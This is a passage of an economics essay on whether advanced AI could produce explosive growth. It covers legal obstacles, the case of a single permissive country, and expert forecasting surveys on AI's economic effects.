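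Clancy objects that the incentive to automate has been growing for a century. Wages have risen, consumers have become richer and firms spend far more on research, yet growth hasn't accelerated. This objection is fair for technical obstacles but less convincing for laws, because no government has ever had to choose between keeping a licensing rule and doubling its economy in three years. However, no government could be sure it faced that choice until growth had already sped up.

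Besiroglu adds that restrictions on AI would be hard to enforce. He estimates that the cost of training a given system falls by 60 percent a year. A system that costs $100 million to train would then cost about $10,000 after ten years, within reach of a hobbyist, and only extensive surveillance could stop people from training one. But a hobbyist's AI can't make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year. Growth that fast requires power stations, mines and chip factories, which are easy to find and which governments already inspect.

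Besiroglu also raises the darker possibility that voters lose their influence. If the economy no longer needs human labour, strikes lose their force, and machines could help a government suppress protests. The people who profit from AI might then write the rules themselves. In that case, institutions wouldn't prevent explosive growth, but far fewer people would benefit from it. Clancy points out that this argument depends on AI already being powerful enough to overcome the other obstacles.

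There is also some evidence that people can adjust to very fast gains in income. China's economy doubled about every eight years for four decades, while hundreds of millions of people moved to cities and changed occupations. At 30 percent growth, an economy would almost triple during a government's four-year term, and most people would probably enjoy being that much richer.

But people who adapt quickly to wealth may not be grateful for it. In July 2026, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat until 2040, even if AI progressed rapidly. It was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 or 5.6. If the forecasts are right, higher incomes alone may not win much lasting support for rapid change.

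### One permissive country

Davidson argues that explosive growth needs only one country willing to remove the obstacles. If the United States and Europe refused, a smaller country could accept the robots, grow explosively and eventually dominate the world economy. Simple arithmetic can test this argument. World growth is the average of each country's growth, weighted by its share of world output. Suppose the permissive country starts with 5 percent of world output, somewhat more than Germany has, and everyone else keeps growing by 3 percent.

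| Yearly growth of the permissive country | Years until world growth reaches 10 percent | Years until world growth reaches 30 percent | Country's output by then (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 8 | never | – |
| 35% | 6 | 17 | 170 |
| 40% | 5 | 13 | 75 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| 100% | less than 1 | 3 | 8 |

A country growing by exactly 30 percent a year can never bring world growth to 30 percent, because slower growth elsewhere lowers the average. At 40 percent, it would need 13 years and would by then produce 73 percent of world output. It could get there quickly only by doubling its output every year, which Binder considers possible for a fully automated economy. If the permissive country started with a quarter of world output, as the United States could, growth of 50 percent a year would bring world growth to 30 percent within four years.

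So one country might be enough in principle, but it would have to grow much faster than the threshold for about a decade, within its own territory. Suppose the country growing at 40 percent began with 5 percent of the world's energy use, and its use rose in step with output. After 13 years it would need about 70 terawatts, more than three times what the world uses today. Spread over an area the size of Germany, that would be about 200 watts per square metre, more than the sunlight that falls there. The country would have to put much of its industry at sea or in other countries, which would have a say in how fast it grew.

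The permissive country would also depend on others for chips and customers. Few countries can make advanced chips, and those that can might refuse to sell them. Foreign governments could impose tariffs on its exports, and the prices of those exports would fall as it sold far more of them. Rivals might instead copy its policies for fear of falling behind economically or militarily. That seems to be the more realistic version of Davidson's argument, because the first country wouldn't have to reach three quarters of world output by itself if its success persuaded several large ones to follow.

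### What economists and forecasters expect

In the most detailed recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to weigh technology and institutions together. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

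Respondents forecast American growth on their present beliefs, and then again on the assumption that AI progress is "rapid". In that scenario, by 2030 AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, and robots can work in any home or factory. Respondents were free to assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay the use of these systems. The table shows median forecasts for yearly growth from 2045 to 2049:

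| Group | On present beliefs | If AI progress is rapid | Typical range if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median forecast is close to 30 percent, although a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for the rapid scenario. On average, the economists gave that scenario a 14 percent chance.

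Their reasons were largely those given in this section and the previous one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists mention the decades earlier technologies took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, and the risk of unrest. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some of the most optimistic respondents thought GDP might stop being a useful measure.

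The economists' forecast for rapid progress looks low to me. It implies that if machines are better than people at most tasks by 2030, the American economy will be only 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. Jones and Tonetti get almost as large a gain, 19 percent, from automating remote computer work alone, using an elasticity of 0.3, which is near the pessimistic end. For much broader automation to add only 25 percent, either weak links must severely limit output or adoption must still be far from complete after twenty years.

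The sample also has weaknesses, since Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts but ended up with 121, and the economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited. Respondents disagreed much more about what advanced AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Whether AI progress was rapid accounted for only about 5 percent of the experts' combined uncertainty about growth in 2050, partly because most of them thought rapid progress unlikely.

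Experts gave somewhat higher numbers in a later survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute conducted with its regular panel between 16 June and 7 July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. For developing economies, the median forecast is close to 6 percent, about the rate they achieved in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty. This concern counts against Davidson's suggestion that poor countries catching up could supply much of the growth.

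Neither survey asked directly about 30 percent growth. But someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent growth can't consistently give 30 percent a higher chance, and most would presumably give it a much lower one. Besiroglu's 65 percent, which assumes AI that can do nearly all human work, is therefore more than six times the highest probability consistent with the median expert's answer for advanced economies in 2050.
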